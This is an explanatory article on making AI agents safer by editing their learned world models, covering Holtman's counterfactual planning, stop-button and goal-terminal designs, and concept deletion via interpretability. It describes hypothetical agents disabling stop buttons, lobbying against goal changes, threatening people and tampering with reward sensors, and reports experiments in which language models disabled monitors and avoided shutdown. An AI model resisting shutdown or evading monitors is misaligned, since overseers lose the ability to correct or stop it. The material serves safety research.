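# Editing learned world models to remove dangerous knowledge before planning

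## World models, planners and what it means to edit one

Several researchers propose making AI agents safer by editing their world models before planning. The method applies to agents that first learn a world model, which predicts how their surroundings respond to actions, and then search its predictions for actions that serve a goal. The edit is meant to keep the search from using certain knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, manipulate people or disable the agent's off switch. Few experiments test the whole method. Much of the evidence comes from language models and from small control tasks such as simulated walking robots, and a result from one kind of system may not hold for the other.

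A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what happens next, given the present state and an action. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* traces the idea to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives and choose the best one before acting.

### The agent loop

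At each step, an agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the text of a web page. It condenses this observation and the earlier ones into a state, s. It then takes an action, a, and the world moves to a new state, s′. A reward function gives each step a number, which is high when things go as the designers intended. The transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state. The rules of chess determine P, but nobody can write P down for a street or a hospital, so the agent estimates it from data. This estimate is the world model.

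Feeding the model's own prediction back in, with another action, yields a prediction two steps ahead, then three, and so on. The resulting sequence of predicted states is a *rollout*. A *planner* is the part of the agent that consults the world model to choose actions that score well on a goal. In the simplest case it looks for the sequence of H actions that maximises

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H ]

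where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at each step, E is the average over the futures that the world model generates, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1, which makes distant rewards count for less. *Model-based reinforcement learning* is the training of an agent by learning a world model and choosing or practising actions inside it. Other agents do without a model and learn only a *policy*: a rule, often a neural network, that maps situations directly to actions. Many systems have both.

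*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, excludes the policy, the reward function and the discount factor from its definition of a world model, because these components only query the model. In principle, designers can therefore change P without changing the goal.

An invented example shows what such a change does. A warehouse robot earns one point for every hour it spends moving boxes in a ten-hour day. After five hours, the staff press its stop button with probability 0.4, and the robot then stands idle for the rest of the day. If it only moves boxes, it can expect 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8 points. If it spends the first hour jamming the button, it earns 9. With an accurate world model, the planner jams the button, although the reward function gives no points for doing so. If the designers alter one prediction, so that jamming has no effect in the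 model on whether the robot stops, the jamming plan scores 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 and the planner moves boxes instead.

The edit leaves the reward function unchanged. The designers accept that the model is now false in one place and that the robot gives up a point it could have had. They could instead have made the model predict that nobody ever presses the button. Moving boxes would then score 10 and jamming 9, so the robot would still move boxes. But the planner would not prepare for a stop at midday, and the robot might leave a stack of boxes in front of a fire exit when it is stopped. Designers therefore have to decide what the model should predict instead of the truth.

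### Three ways to use a learned model

How well the simple picture above holds depends on how the agent uses its model. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, runs a search each time it chooses a move. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes three functions that the system uses. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second, the dynamics function, takes a hidden state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third, the prediction function, takes a hidden state and returns a value (how well the game should go from there) and a policy (which moves look promising). A tree search calls the dynamics and prediction functions repeatedly, going deeper where the estimates look good, and the agent favours the moves that the search visited most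 often. MuZero runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. It matched AlphaZero, an earlier system that had the rules of Go, chess and shogi built in.

Two features of MuZero would make it hard to edit. First, its hidden states need not correspond to anything in the real environment, because training only requires them to yield good predictions of reward, value and policy. There may be no part of the network that represents "the button". Second, all three functions train together, so the policy learns from the results of past searches. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that the trained system still played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network alone. An edit to the dynamics function would not change what the policy had already learned.

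Agents in the Dreamer family train on experience simulated by their world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested the third version on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. The agent has a world model, a policy network (the actor) and a network that estimates future reward (the critic). During training, it starts from situations in its stored experience and rolls the model forward 16 steps, with the actor choosing the actions. The critic estimates the reward beyond the sixteenth step. The discount is 0.997 per step, so a reward a hundred steps away still counts for about 74% of its full value. The actor then shifts towards actions that led to high totals. In the real environment, the agent samples its actions from the actor without looking ahead.

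The timing of an edit therefore matters more in Dreamer than in MuZero. Designers have to alter the model before the actor practises in it, because altering it afterwards doesn't change an actor that has already learned. He and Zhang (2026), who developed *ADE* to remove planted faults and outdated physics from Dreamer models, point out that planning in these agents relies entirely on imagined rollouts, so a corrupted transition directly misguides control. This dependence also helps editors, because a transition they falsify on purpose should affect control just as directly.

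Some versions of Dreamer have a natural point at which to edit the world model. The second version, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), keeps the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn from it, so their training cannot overwrite an edit, although further training of the world model on new experience could. Dreamer 4 separates the stages more sharply. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train the world model on video, then fine-tune it to predict actions and rewards from recorded play, and finally freeze its main network while the policy improves in imagined rollouts. This agent was the first to obtain diamonds in Minecraft from recorded data alone, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Its architecture lets the policy read from the world model but not the reverse, which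 keeps the world model's predictions from depending on the current task.

An editor could change the world model before the final training stage. But by then the policy has already learned to imitate recorded players, and the final stage keeps it close to a frozen copy of that imitating policy. If the recordings contain the unwanted behaviour, falsifying the world model's predictions removes one source of it but leaves what the policy learned by imitation.

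In the third arrangement, a language model predicts outcomes in words while a separate program runs the plan. *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes WebDreamer, an agent that works this way on websites. A language model proposes several actions, discards the irrelevant ones and briefly describes how each of the others would change the page. It then grades each imagined result as complete (1.0), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0), and the program averages several grades per action and takes the action with the highest average. In one example, the task involves finding a disk, and the choices are to click "Office Products", click "Electronics" or type "Disk" into the search box. "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8. With OpenAI's GPT-4o in all the roles, WebDreamer succeeded on 23.6% of tasks in the VisualWebArena test, compared with 17.6%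 for an agent that reacts page by page. On live websites in the Online-Mind2Web test, success rose from 26% to 37%.

The web agent's world model makes its predictions in text. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such models, lists as a distinguishing feature that people can read, edit and check the simulated dynamics. This makes the web agent look like the easiest of the three to edit, but people can read only the output, and the knowledge behind it stays in the network's weights. In WebDreamer's main configuration, the same network also proposes and grades the actions. Gu and colleagues also trained a smaller, separate predictor, which did nearly as well as GPT-4o on live sites. Removing a fact from that predictor would still leave GPT-4o able to propose an action that depends on the fact.

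Later work has pursued both options. In *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026), the task agent chooses actions and the language model only predicts their consequences. The Qwen Team trained *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) on more than ten million recorded interactions with terminals, phones, browsers and other software. They tried it both as a simulator for a separate agent and as the starting point for an agent that predicts and acts with one network. Only when it is a separate simulator could an editor change the world model without also changing the agent. The simulator also accepts written instructions to depart from reality, for example to hide an answer from simulated search results, so designers can falsify a planning environment without changing any weights.

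Language models may not contain one coherent world model to edit. Quanta Magazine reports the view that they instead hold "bags of heuristics", many disconnected rules of thumb. Researchers at Harvard and MIT trained a language model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan, but its performance collapsed when they blocked 1% of the streets. Such a network may store a single fact in many places, and an editor would have to find them all.

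### Three kinds of dangerous knowledge

*Dangerous knowledge* here means knowledge that designers want to keep from the planner. It covers three rather different things.

The most familiar kind of dangerous knowledge is knowledge of weapons and other means of attack. Much of it is dual use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives the example of virology, which helps one researcher create a vaccine and could help someone else design a deadly pathogen. The worry is mostly about the person who sets the goal, because a planner with an accurate model of the relevant biology can turn a malicious request into a workable sequence of steps. Without that model, rollouts reach the harmful outcome only by luck, and the search has no basis for ranking plans.

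Knowledge of people is dangerous even when the user is benign. Li and colleagues count models of the user as text world models, including models of the user's preferences and intentions and how these change over a conversation. An assistant needs to predict these things to explain well, but the same predictions can be used to find the sentence that will make a tired manager approve a request without reading it. People control money, permissions and access, so for many goals some of the highest-scoring rollouts depend on someone's decision, and a planner that maximises reward does not distinguish between informing that person and deceiving them.

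The third case, which the warehouse example illustrates, is the agent's own controls. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, examines an emergency stop button, an interlock that halts the agent before it can rapidly increase its own intelligence, and a terminal through which people correct its reward function. Each can lower the agent's score under its current reward function, so a planner that can predict their effects has a reason to interfere with them. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, argues more generally that agents with world models are more capable of deception and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) because they can simulate the consequences of their actions.

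These differences affect what editing can achieve. An agent that books travel loses little if its model contains no virology, but it could hardly do its job without a model of how people respond to messages. If an editor removes the agent's knowledge of the controls, the agent can relearn it, because it observes the button every day.

### Where designers can intervene

Designers can intervene at four points between data and behaviour. They can filter the training data so that the model never learns the material. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* supports this approach, arguing that a model that does not know how to build a bomb is unlikely to be much help with one, even if it never refuses a request. They can alter the model after it has learned. They can change the planner's goal, for instance by penalising deception, and leave the knowledge in place. Or they can guard the output by training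 the system to refuse and running classifiers on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic does both and notes that they leave the knowledge in the underlying model unchanged.

The central proposal is to edit the world model after the agent has learned it and before the planner uses it. Designers first let the agent learn the most accurate world model it can. They then identify the situations and actions that involve dangerous knowledge and produce a *planning model*, which gives different predictions for those cases and the same predictions everywhere else. The planner then searches, or the policy practises, with this edited model. Parmar offers a way to measure the edit, using the average gap between the model's probabilities for the next state and the true ones. Engineers normally try to shrink this gap everywhere, but an editor deliberately widens it in a chosen region while trying not to widen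 it anywhere else. The original model can stay in use for other work, such as monitoring the agent, as long as the planner has no access to it.

Researchers hold four competing positions. Holtman would keep the learned model intact and have the agent plan with a second, deliberately false one. Others want to make the whole world model readable so that people can find a concept and delete it. Advocates of data filtering would keep dangerous knowledge out during training rather than delete it later. Opponents of all three approaches would leave the model accurate and change the planner's goal, because they think a capable agent with a bad goal will work around a gap in its knowledge.

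They part on four points:

- whether designers can keep the model and the planner apart, given that systems such as MuZero train them together;
- whether anyone can cut a piece of knowledge out of a trained network without missing copies of it or damaging what lies nearby;
- whether the knowledge comes back, either through a little retraining or because the agent works it out again from what it still has;
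- how much worse the agent does its legitimate work with the knowledge gone.

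## Planning in a deliberately false model

In counterfactual planning, an agent learns an accurate model of the world and then plans in a different one. Koen Holtman proposed this design in 2021 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem solving. Holtman was concerned about badly specified goals. Designers will probably get the goal slightly wrong, so they need ways to stop and correct the agent, and the agent should have no reason to resist.

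Holtman introduces the precise meaning of "counterfactual" with a game in which a player throws a green die and a red die, and the score is their sum. A diagram of the game has an arrow from each die to the score. If someone copies the diagram and puts a six on every face of the red die, the copy describes a game that nobody is playing, but the same mathematics applies, and the average score rises from 7 to 9.5. A counterfactual planner edits a copy of its world model in the same way.

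### The learning world and the planning world

Holtman describes each agent with two diagrams. One, the *learning world*, shows the world in which the agent really acts. After each step, the agent adds the old state, the action and the new state to its *observational record*, o. A learning system turns this record into the learned world model, which Holtman writes as a function, L. Holtman calls the learning reasonable if L eventually comes close enough to the true transition function to meet the designers' standard.

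This standard does not mention reward. Researchers usually judge a learning agent by how much reward it collects, so an agent that passes up reward looks like a poor learner. Holtman thinks this habit has made stop buttons seem harder to build than they are, because it leads researchers to overlook designs that learn well and then plan badly on purpose.

The *planning world* exists only inside the agent's computer, and is the world that the planning model describes. It starts from the current real state, s, and changes as L predicts, and the planner looks for the policy that earns the most reward there. An *agent definition* joins the two worlds:

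π(o, s) = π*ₚ(s), where the learning system derives L from o

The left side is the agent's action in the real world, given its record and the current state. The right side is the action that the best policy in planning world p takes in that state. At every step the agent builds a new planning world, finds the best action there and performs it in the real world. If the planning world is as accurate as L allows, this is ordinary model-based reinforcement learning, and Holtman calls the result a factual planning agent. The safety designs keep the same learning process but make the planning world deliberately inaccurate.

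The simplest example is an agent with a short time horizon. Its planning world ends after N steps, although the agent goes on acting indefinitely. If N is 50, a plan that spends 60 steps building new equipment has drawbacks but no benefits in the planning world, so the agent never starts it. Overseers then have fewer long schemes to look for, and a mistake in the reward function about the distant future does little harm. Holtman adds that short-sightedness gives people a weakness to exploit if they ever have to fight the agent. Dreamer's 16-step rollouts do not have this effect, because its critic also counts later rewards.

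### Deleting the effect of the stop button

The safety-interlock agent has an operating mode, which is either "go" or "stop". In "stop" it does nothing, permanently. Three events switch it over:

- someone presses the emergency stop button;
- the agent has run for longer than a set time, which covers the case where its overseers can no longer act;
- the total reward that the planner expects rises above a set limit.

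Holtman treats the expected reward as a measure of the agent's power, whether that power comes from intelligence or resources. A sudden jump in expected reward could mean that the agent is improving itself faster than people can respond.

The planning world has no operating mode. It still contains the button, and L may well predict that someone will press it, but pressing it does not stop the planning world's agent from acting.

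Suppose a job lasts ten steps and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step of work. Someone presses the stop button after the third step with probability 0.5. The agent can disable the button, but this uses up the first step.

| Plan | Accurate model | Button's effect deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Work throughout | 3 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5 | 10 |
| Disable the button, then work | 9 | 9 |

With the accurate model, the planner disables the button. It would do so even if a press were much less likely. If the probability of a press, p, is above one in seven, working throughout earns 10 − 7p, which is less than the 9 earned by disabling the button. With the button's effect deleted from the model, the return from working no longer depends on p, and the planner has no reason to disable the button because doing so only wastes a step.

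In reality the button works as before. The agent starts work, stops if someone presses the button, and earns 6.5 on average, although its planner predicts 10. Unlike the edited warehouse robot, Holtman's agent plans as if it will carry on after the press, so it doesn't prepare to stop.

Holtman distinguishes the agent in the planning world, which maximises the reward function, from the agent in the real world, which does not. The real-world agent carries out whatever policy the planning world produces, and nothing in its design compares that policy with a better one. Holtman therefore argues that the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would notice that the interlocks reduce its reward and remove them confuses the two agents.

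A practical advantage of the design is that engineers don't have to find "the button" inside a neural network, which they may not be able to do. L predicts the surroundings, including the physical button. A separate, hand-written part of the program decides whether the agent may act, and the designers leave that part out of the planning world.

But L must not have learned the button's effect by itself, and there is a real risk that it has, because the observational record after a press contains only "do nothing" actions. The data therefore fit two explanations equally well. The machinery may stand still because the agent sends no commands, or because a pressed button freezes it. If the learning system learns the second explanation, the planning world contains the fact that the designers left out. Holtman discusses the general form of this error, in which a model fits every recorded observation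 but its predictions do not depend on the agent's choice of action. Random exploration and a preference for simpler models usually prevent this, but a stopped agent does not explore, so here the designers depend mostly on how the learning system generalises.

### A terminal for correcting the goal

Holtman's third agent has a terminal through which people can replace its reward function while it runs. For example, people who want the agent to make others happy might start with a function that counts smiles. If the agent then discovers drugs that make people smile, they can replace the function with one that excludes anyone who has taken those drugs.

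Such a terminal is dangerous when the planning world is accurate. In Holtman's example, the current reward function counts new paperclips, and the agent has two possible actions. It can make 10 paperclips, or it can use its own machinery to enter a new reward function that gives a reward of 10^10,000 at every step. The second action earns nothing in the first step but so much in the next that the planner chooses it. The agent would also fight anyone who tried to stop it, because even a 1% chance of winning has a higher expected reward than any number of paperclips it could make.

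The safer version scores every future step in the planning world with the current reward function. The terminal's signal can still change in that world, but the change doesn't affect the score. Entering the enormous function therefore earns nothing in the first step and gives no advantage later, whereas making paperclips earns 10 immediately. When people actually enter a new function, the next planning world starts with it, and the agent switches to the new goal without having planned for the switch.

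Holtman generalises this into a method. The designers draw a diagram of the planning world, trace every path by which an action could change the reward through the thing they want the agent to leave alone, and cut or redirect those paths. An agent is *indifferent* to something if forcing that thing to take any other value would leave the expected reward unchanged. Keeping the agent useful is harder than making it indifferent, since deleting the reward function would make it indifferent to everything.

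The same method yields a question-answering system that has no incentive to manipulate its readers. A system rewarded when its predictions come true may learn to phrase them so that people make them come true. In Holtman's version, the people in the planning world always see a blank screen, so the planner picks the answer that best predicts what would happen if nobody read it. The learning problem is again difficult, because the real screen is never blank and the record has no examples of how people behave when it is. Holtman suggests using occasions when people had asked about something else, since the answers they saw then also contained no information about the present question.

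### Simulated people who find the terminal dead

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, had already simulated an agent with such a terminal. That agent keeps an accurate world model, and its reward includes an extra term exactly equal to what it loses whenever people change its goal. According to Holtman, it behaves identically to the counterfactual planner, so the results also apply to that planner. The simulations involve no machine learning and use toy worlds with a handful of actions, where the agent has the exact rules from the start.

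In the first toy world, the agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. Its reward function gives 2 for a petrol car and 1 for an electric one. After the sixth step, people enter a new function that gives −2 for a petrol car. At each step the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and spend the rest of its resources on lobbying to delay the change. An ordinary agent lobbied at every lobbying strength above zero Holtman tried, and strong enough lobbying prevented the change entirely. The agent with the extra term never lobbied.

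In the second toy world, people can also attack the factory. If they enter the new function and the factory keeps making petrol cars, they conclude that something has broken, and after three steps they attack and disable its petrol equipment. This never happens in reality, because the terminal works. But the agent evaluates an imagined future in which the terminal has no effect and the attack does happen. Entering the new function starts the countdown to that attack, so the agent has a reason to delay the change. It lobbied when each act of lobbying added between 0.4 and 0.8 of a step of delay. Weaker lobbying achieved too little to be worthwhile. When lobbying was stronger, it could hold off the imagined attack for most of the factory's life, so the agent didn't need to delay the change itself.

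Holtman found it encouraging that the incentive vanished in the more powerful agents, though this result comes from a single toy world with one kind of influence. The cause of the incentive looks more general. A commenter in the forum discussion of *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* noted that people who have just used a terminal and see nothing happen will try to fix the robot. If a planning model is false about the button but accurate about people, it predicts how people will behave when their button fails, and the planner responds to that prediction.

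### How the agent could still resist

Holtman's main failure case for the stop button also involves people. Deleting the button's effect removes the direct incentive to disable it, but indirect incentives can remain. An agent that makes paperclips may consider threatening to kill people unless they help. If L models people well, it predicts that they give in more readily once they can't reach the stop button. Suppose, in the ten-step example, that blocking the button in the first step makes threats effective and doubles the reward for each of the other nine steps. Blocking then scores 18 in the false model, compared with 10 for working without threats.

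The outcome depends on who the model predicts will reach the button first. If it predicts that the overseers always will, the plan is worthless and the agent doesn't try it. If the plan's expected reward exceeds the power limit, the interlock stops the agent before it takes the first step. Holtman accepts that the agent is unsafe when it expects to reach the button first but its expected reward doesn't exceed the limit.

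The agent may also damage its controls for reasons unrelated to stopping, such as dismantling a terminal to make paperclips from its metal. Holtman proposes putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal near the factory, so that dismantling the terminal is never the easiest way to get metal.

Two further failures can occur in almost any agent that learns while it acts. L may be wrong about some action, so that a step that looks harmless in the planning world breaks an interlock in the real one. The agent may also break an interlock by accident while trying a random action to learn. Holtman says no known technique reduces these risks to zero and recommends several independent safeguards, so that all of them would have to fail at once.

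An agent could also build a second agent to help with its work. It would have no reason to give the helper a stop button, since interlocks play no part in its planning world. The power limit might halt the first agent before it finished building the helper. If the limit trips after the helper is finished, the first agent stops but the helper keeps running. Holtman lists this problem as unsolved.

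### Protecting the computer that does the planning

All these designs assume that the agent won't interfere with its own computer, but it may have a strong reason to. Suppose a sensor counts paperclips and sends the count to the computer, where the reward function uses it. The agent can raise the count by making paperclips, tampering with the sensor or writing a larger number into the computer's memory. Writing to the memory could also destroy the interlock software.

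Holtman first caps the reward, for example at 5,000 paperclips per step, so a plan to tamper can gain at most a fixed total, B. Holtman then adds alarm sensors around the computer and the paperclip counter, with a penalty of β × B for each step in which they detect an intruder. If the agent has a 99% chance of getting in unnoticed and β is 200, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 200B = 2B, twice the most it could gain.

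A very large penalty may lead the agent to defend the protected zone against innocent passers-by. Holtman therefore adds a decoy button in a separate zone with a weaker penalty. Pressing it gives the agent more reward than B, so an agent that finds an easy way past the alarms goes for this button first, which shuts the agent down. The agent's planning world leaves out the shutdown, which would otherwise deter it from pressing the button.

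If engineers can read the model's description of the world as a list of objects, they can also edit the list. They might add a nonexistent barrier around the computer, or give the people in the planning world powerful weapons so that the agent does not expect to win a fight. Holtman warns that arming the people could backfire with the terminal agent. In the simulated factory, people attack when they find that their terminal doesn't work, and a stronger attack gives the agent more reason to prevent them from using the terminal. Hiding real weapons from the planner suits the terminal agent better.

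### Later work on the same incentive

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues that Holtman's 2020 design has much the same restriction as an older proposal, which works only if the modelled state leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. Hudson's alternative keeps the model accurate and puts the false assumption into the reward. The agent gets a real option to refuse any shutdown or change of goal without penalty. The designers score each action by the reward it would bring if the agent refused, and add a small bonus for accepting.

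The scores in the ten-step example are almost the same: 10 for working, 9 for disabling the button, and slightly more than 10 for working while accepting shutdown. But Hudson's agent can know that it will stop. The refusal option also helps with the gap in the observational record, because the agent sometimes refuses during training and so gathers real data on what happens when it continues.

Hudson trained agents in small grid worlds. In one, two kinds of tile on the way to a target could trigger a shutdown, and the agent could press a button to disable either kind. Only one kind was an official channel for shutdown requests. The agent was supposed to disable the unofficial kind, leave the official one working and accept a shutdown from it. Agents trained with the transformed reward did this most of the time. Agents trained in other ways, including some with a built-in rule to accept official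 requests, almost never did. Hudson also tested three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, with a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of runs, compared with 1% when a prompt described the transformed goal. They cheated about as often with the prompt as without it. The language models received the goal as an instruction and nobody altered what they knew, so this result supports the scoring rule more than it supports false world models.

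Researchers disagree about whether current systems have the motive that these designs remove. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen language models worked on mathematics problems and learned midway that the next request would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. A plain instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less in the two OpenAI models but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Thorstad concludes that unclear instructions explain much of the behaviour, and that nobody has shown that agents would resist a clear and urgent request to continue with something catastrophic.

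That experiment, like most, measures what a system does once shutdown is under way. Holtman's designs target the incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button in the first place. *ShutdownMod* (2026), a test of AI agents, also doesn't measure this incentive, so an agent that talked its operator out of ever requesting a shutdown would score as fully compliant.

### A false model as a legal requirement

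Holtman (2021), in *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, applies the idea to companies and markets instead of future AGI. The paper is written for participants in policy debates and has no mathematics. Holtman proposes that a regulator could require powerful AI systems to use a "specifically incorrect world model", and gives an example.

In a hypothetical example, a company lets a reinforcement learner deal with customers through its website and rewards it for profit. Customers who feel mistreated may complain to the regulator, which may fine the company. As the system's model improves, it learns which customers are likely to complain, gives them good service and neglects the others. The system treats a fine as a price, and if every company does the same, competition pushes them all to cheat more skilfully. In 2021, Holtman thought this scenario would require at least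 one more major technical breakthrough.

The proposed remedy is to remove the regulator from the model that drives decisions, so that the system can no longer work out which customers it can safely mistreat. Suppose, for illustration, that proper service costs 10 and a fine costs 100. With an accurate model, the system properly serves only customers whose chance of complaining is above 10%. With the regulator removed, it no longer accounts for fines and has no financial reason to serve anyone properly. It then treats customers more equally, but may treat them all badly.

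The edit therefore needs a second safeguard, and Holtman describes two options. One is a program that checks each proposed action against hand-written legal rules and removes the illegal ones before the planner scores the rest. In an advertising system, for example, it would remove the option of showing gambling advertisements to children. The other is a term in the reward function that penalizes bad treatment itself. Holtman also considers multiplying every fine by 100. In the invented example, this would lower the threshold from a 10% chance of complaint to 0.1%, but it would still not cover customers who never complain.

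Holtman points out that society already makes similar demands of people. A shopkeeper who knows that one gender is more profitable to serve must still treat men and women alike. Civil servants must ignore certain facts about the citizens they deal with. Even small children can agree to pretend that the floor is lava and act accordingly. But applying such a rule to a machine requires defining what it means to ignore something, such as a person's gender, and fairness research has found that reasonable definitions can conflict. Holtman would leave the choice of definition to public debate.

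*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, argues that nothing inside an AI agent can guarantee that it will stop, and that the law should instead require permissions and barriers that work without the agent's cooperation. In the forum discussion of *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures*, a commenter worried that the learning system would compensate for the edit. Holtman thinks designers can prevent this.

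The market examples also lack the main technical advantage of the stop-button design. A stop signal reaches the agent through a channel that engineers built, so they can disconnect it in the planning world without looking inside L. Holtman describes this as wrapping the learned model in a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. Information about a customer's gender or a regulator's habits has no separate channel, because the system learns it from thousands of small clues and stores it across the network's weights. If the learned model is itself a causal graph, engineers can edit it automatically to meet at least one definition of fairness. Holtman wrote in 2021 that a program that could reliably edit a deep neural network to turn the floor into lava was still an open research problem.

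## Making the whole model readable so that concepts can be deleted

Thane Ruthenis, an independent AI safety researcher, wants to make the whole learned world model readable before anyone edits it. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023), Ruthenis imagines tools that work only on an AGI's world model. People could use them to see what the system knows, add or remove concepts and run simulations, but its plans and values would stay opaque. Ruthenis argues that this access would be enough to make the system safe.

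Ruthenis mainly wants to use a readable model to specify an agent's goal, rather than to delete concepts. People care about abstract things, such as the welfare of others, but designers usually have to write a reward function in terms of what sensors can measure. With a readable model, they could find the concept they care about and define the goal in terms of it. They could then retrain the existing agent, or keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write a search program by hand. A new policy would not inherit any unwanted goals that the old one had formed.

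Starting again from the bare model also lets designers edit it before training the new policy, as one commenter noted in the forum discussion. Another planned to make the model the new policy's only source of knowledge, so that the policy would practise in simulations and never see the original data. That would avoid the difficulty with Dreamer 4, whose policy has already imitated recorded players by the time an editor could change its model.

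### Why a capable agent might have one tidy model

Ruthenis expects capable agents to keep their knowledge in a single module, where an editor could find it, and gives the example of an AI that plays chess and argues with people. If the two activities never happen together, the AI can learn a separate model for each. If its opponent argues with it during a game, the argument may distract the opponent, and the opponent's moves may reveal how they think. The AI then predicts better with one model that covers both activities. It can also make plans that combine them, such as starting an argument to win the game. An agent with broad goals can't know in advance which facts will matter, so its planner needs access to all of them.

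This shared access is also why Ruthenis expects a consistent format. The planner and the agent's learned habits have to read the same concepts, which would be difficult if each concept had its own encoding. People who worked out the common encoding could read the whole model at once instead of one concept at a time. An agent that revises its model as it runs would also need operations such as "remove a concept" or "propagate an update", which engineers might be able to find and use.

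Ruthenis concedes that language models do not seem to work this way. ROME, a method for editing single facts in a language model, can make a model answer questions about the Eiffel Tower as if it stood in Rome, but the edited model does not mention the tower when asked about Rome. An edit to a fact about cheese also does not carry over to particular kinds of cheese. There are three possible explanations: language models may have a unified world model that researchers have not yet found, such a model may form only in more capable systems, or perhaps nothing in training favours one. Ruthenis thinks the answer is a mixture of the first two. If a unified model forms only in more capable systems, editors could not practise the method on weak systems before they needed it on dangerous ones.

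The chess example also shows a problem with deleting concepts. In a unified model, the concept of distraction helps predict chess moves, so deleting it makes those predictions worse. If the model keeps its predictions accurate in some other way, it still predicts that opponents blunder more during arguments, and a planner could exploit that pattern without any concept of distraction.

### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

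Even a tidy model would be hard to edit if people did not recognise its concepts. Ruthenis relies here on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which John Wentworth set out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It combines three claims:

- For most physical systems, a short summary captures everything that matters far away. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox does.
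- These summaries are the concepts that people use every day.
- Many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth presented this as an empirical claim and wrote that the tools to test it did not yet exist.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out when one learner's concept is guaranteed to have a counterpart in another's. Two agents make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain the connection between them with different hidden variables. One agent's hidden variable, Λ, is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation:

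P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The first condition is that X₁ carries no further information about X₂ once Λ is known. The second, redundancy, is that X₁ alone determines Λ and so does X₂ alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions. Two distant parts of the gas have the same temperature, so either part is enough to determine it, and their molecules are independent given that temperature. The bias of a loaded die meets only the first condition. It accounts for any connection between two rolls, but one roll isn't enough to determine it.

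If Λ is natural, the other agent's hidden variable always determines it. That variable has to carry all the information that X₁ and X₂ share, and Λ is part of what they share. Only natural latents have this guarantee, because the other agent could use X₁ as its hidden variable, and X₁ determines Λ only if Λ is redundant. If the conditions hold approximately, so do both results.

The theorem supports the search for a concept but also shows why deleting one is difficult. Any model that fully accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂ contains Λ in some form, so an editor cannot remove Λ and keep that account accurate. A planner that observes X₁ or X₂ alone could also work out Λ again. The theorem doesn't show where in a network to look for Λ, and *The Plan*, a 2025 update on this line of research, still lists how networks represent natural abstractions as an open question. Some sets of observations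 have no natural latent at all.

It is also doubtful that all dangerous knowledge consists of natural concepts. In the forum discussion of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one commenter found the hypothesis more plausible for trees than for justice, because ideas of justice depend on human instincts and their evolutionary history. Another said that traditional Polynesian navigators track an imagined reference island against the stars, and that some Western anthropologists mistook this island for an emergency refuge. Wentworth replied that minds need not all use the same abstractions, but that natural abstractions are distinct enough to leave no doubt about which one a mind is using. The concept of manipulation seems more like justice than like trees. To delete it but keep honest persuasion, an editor needs a clear boundary between the two, and people disagree about where that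 boundary lies.

Experiments partly support the claim that learners converge. Earlier studies reported that vision and language networks become more alike as they grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that common similarity scores rise with the width of the networks and the number of layers compared, even when the networks are unrelated. They measured this chance similarity by shuffling the pairs of inputs, and when they corrected for it, most of the overall resemblance disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same pattern with a different measure of distance.

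Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested world models that a planner uses in five simulated control tasks. They gave each model a different ready-made image network and trained the part that predicts the next state. The models built on transformers, the design behind most current language models, came to group situations in similar ways, but a model built on ResNet, an older design, did not.

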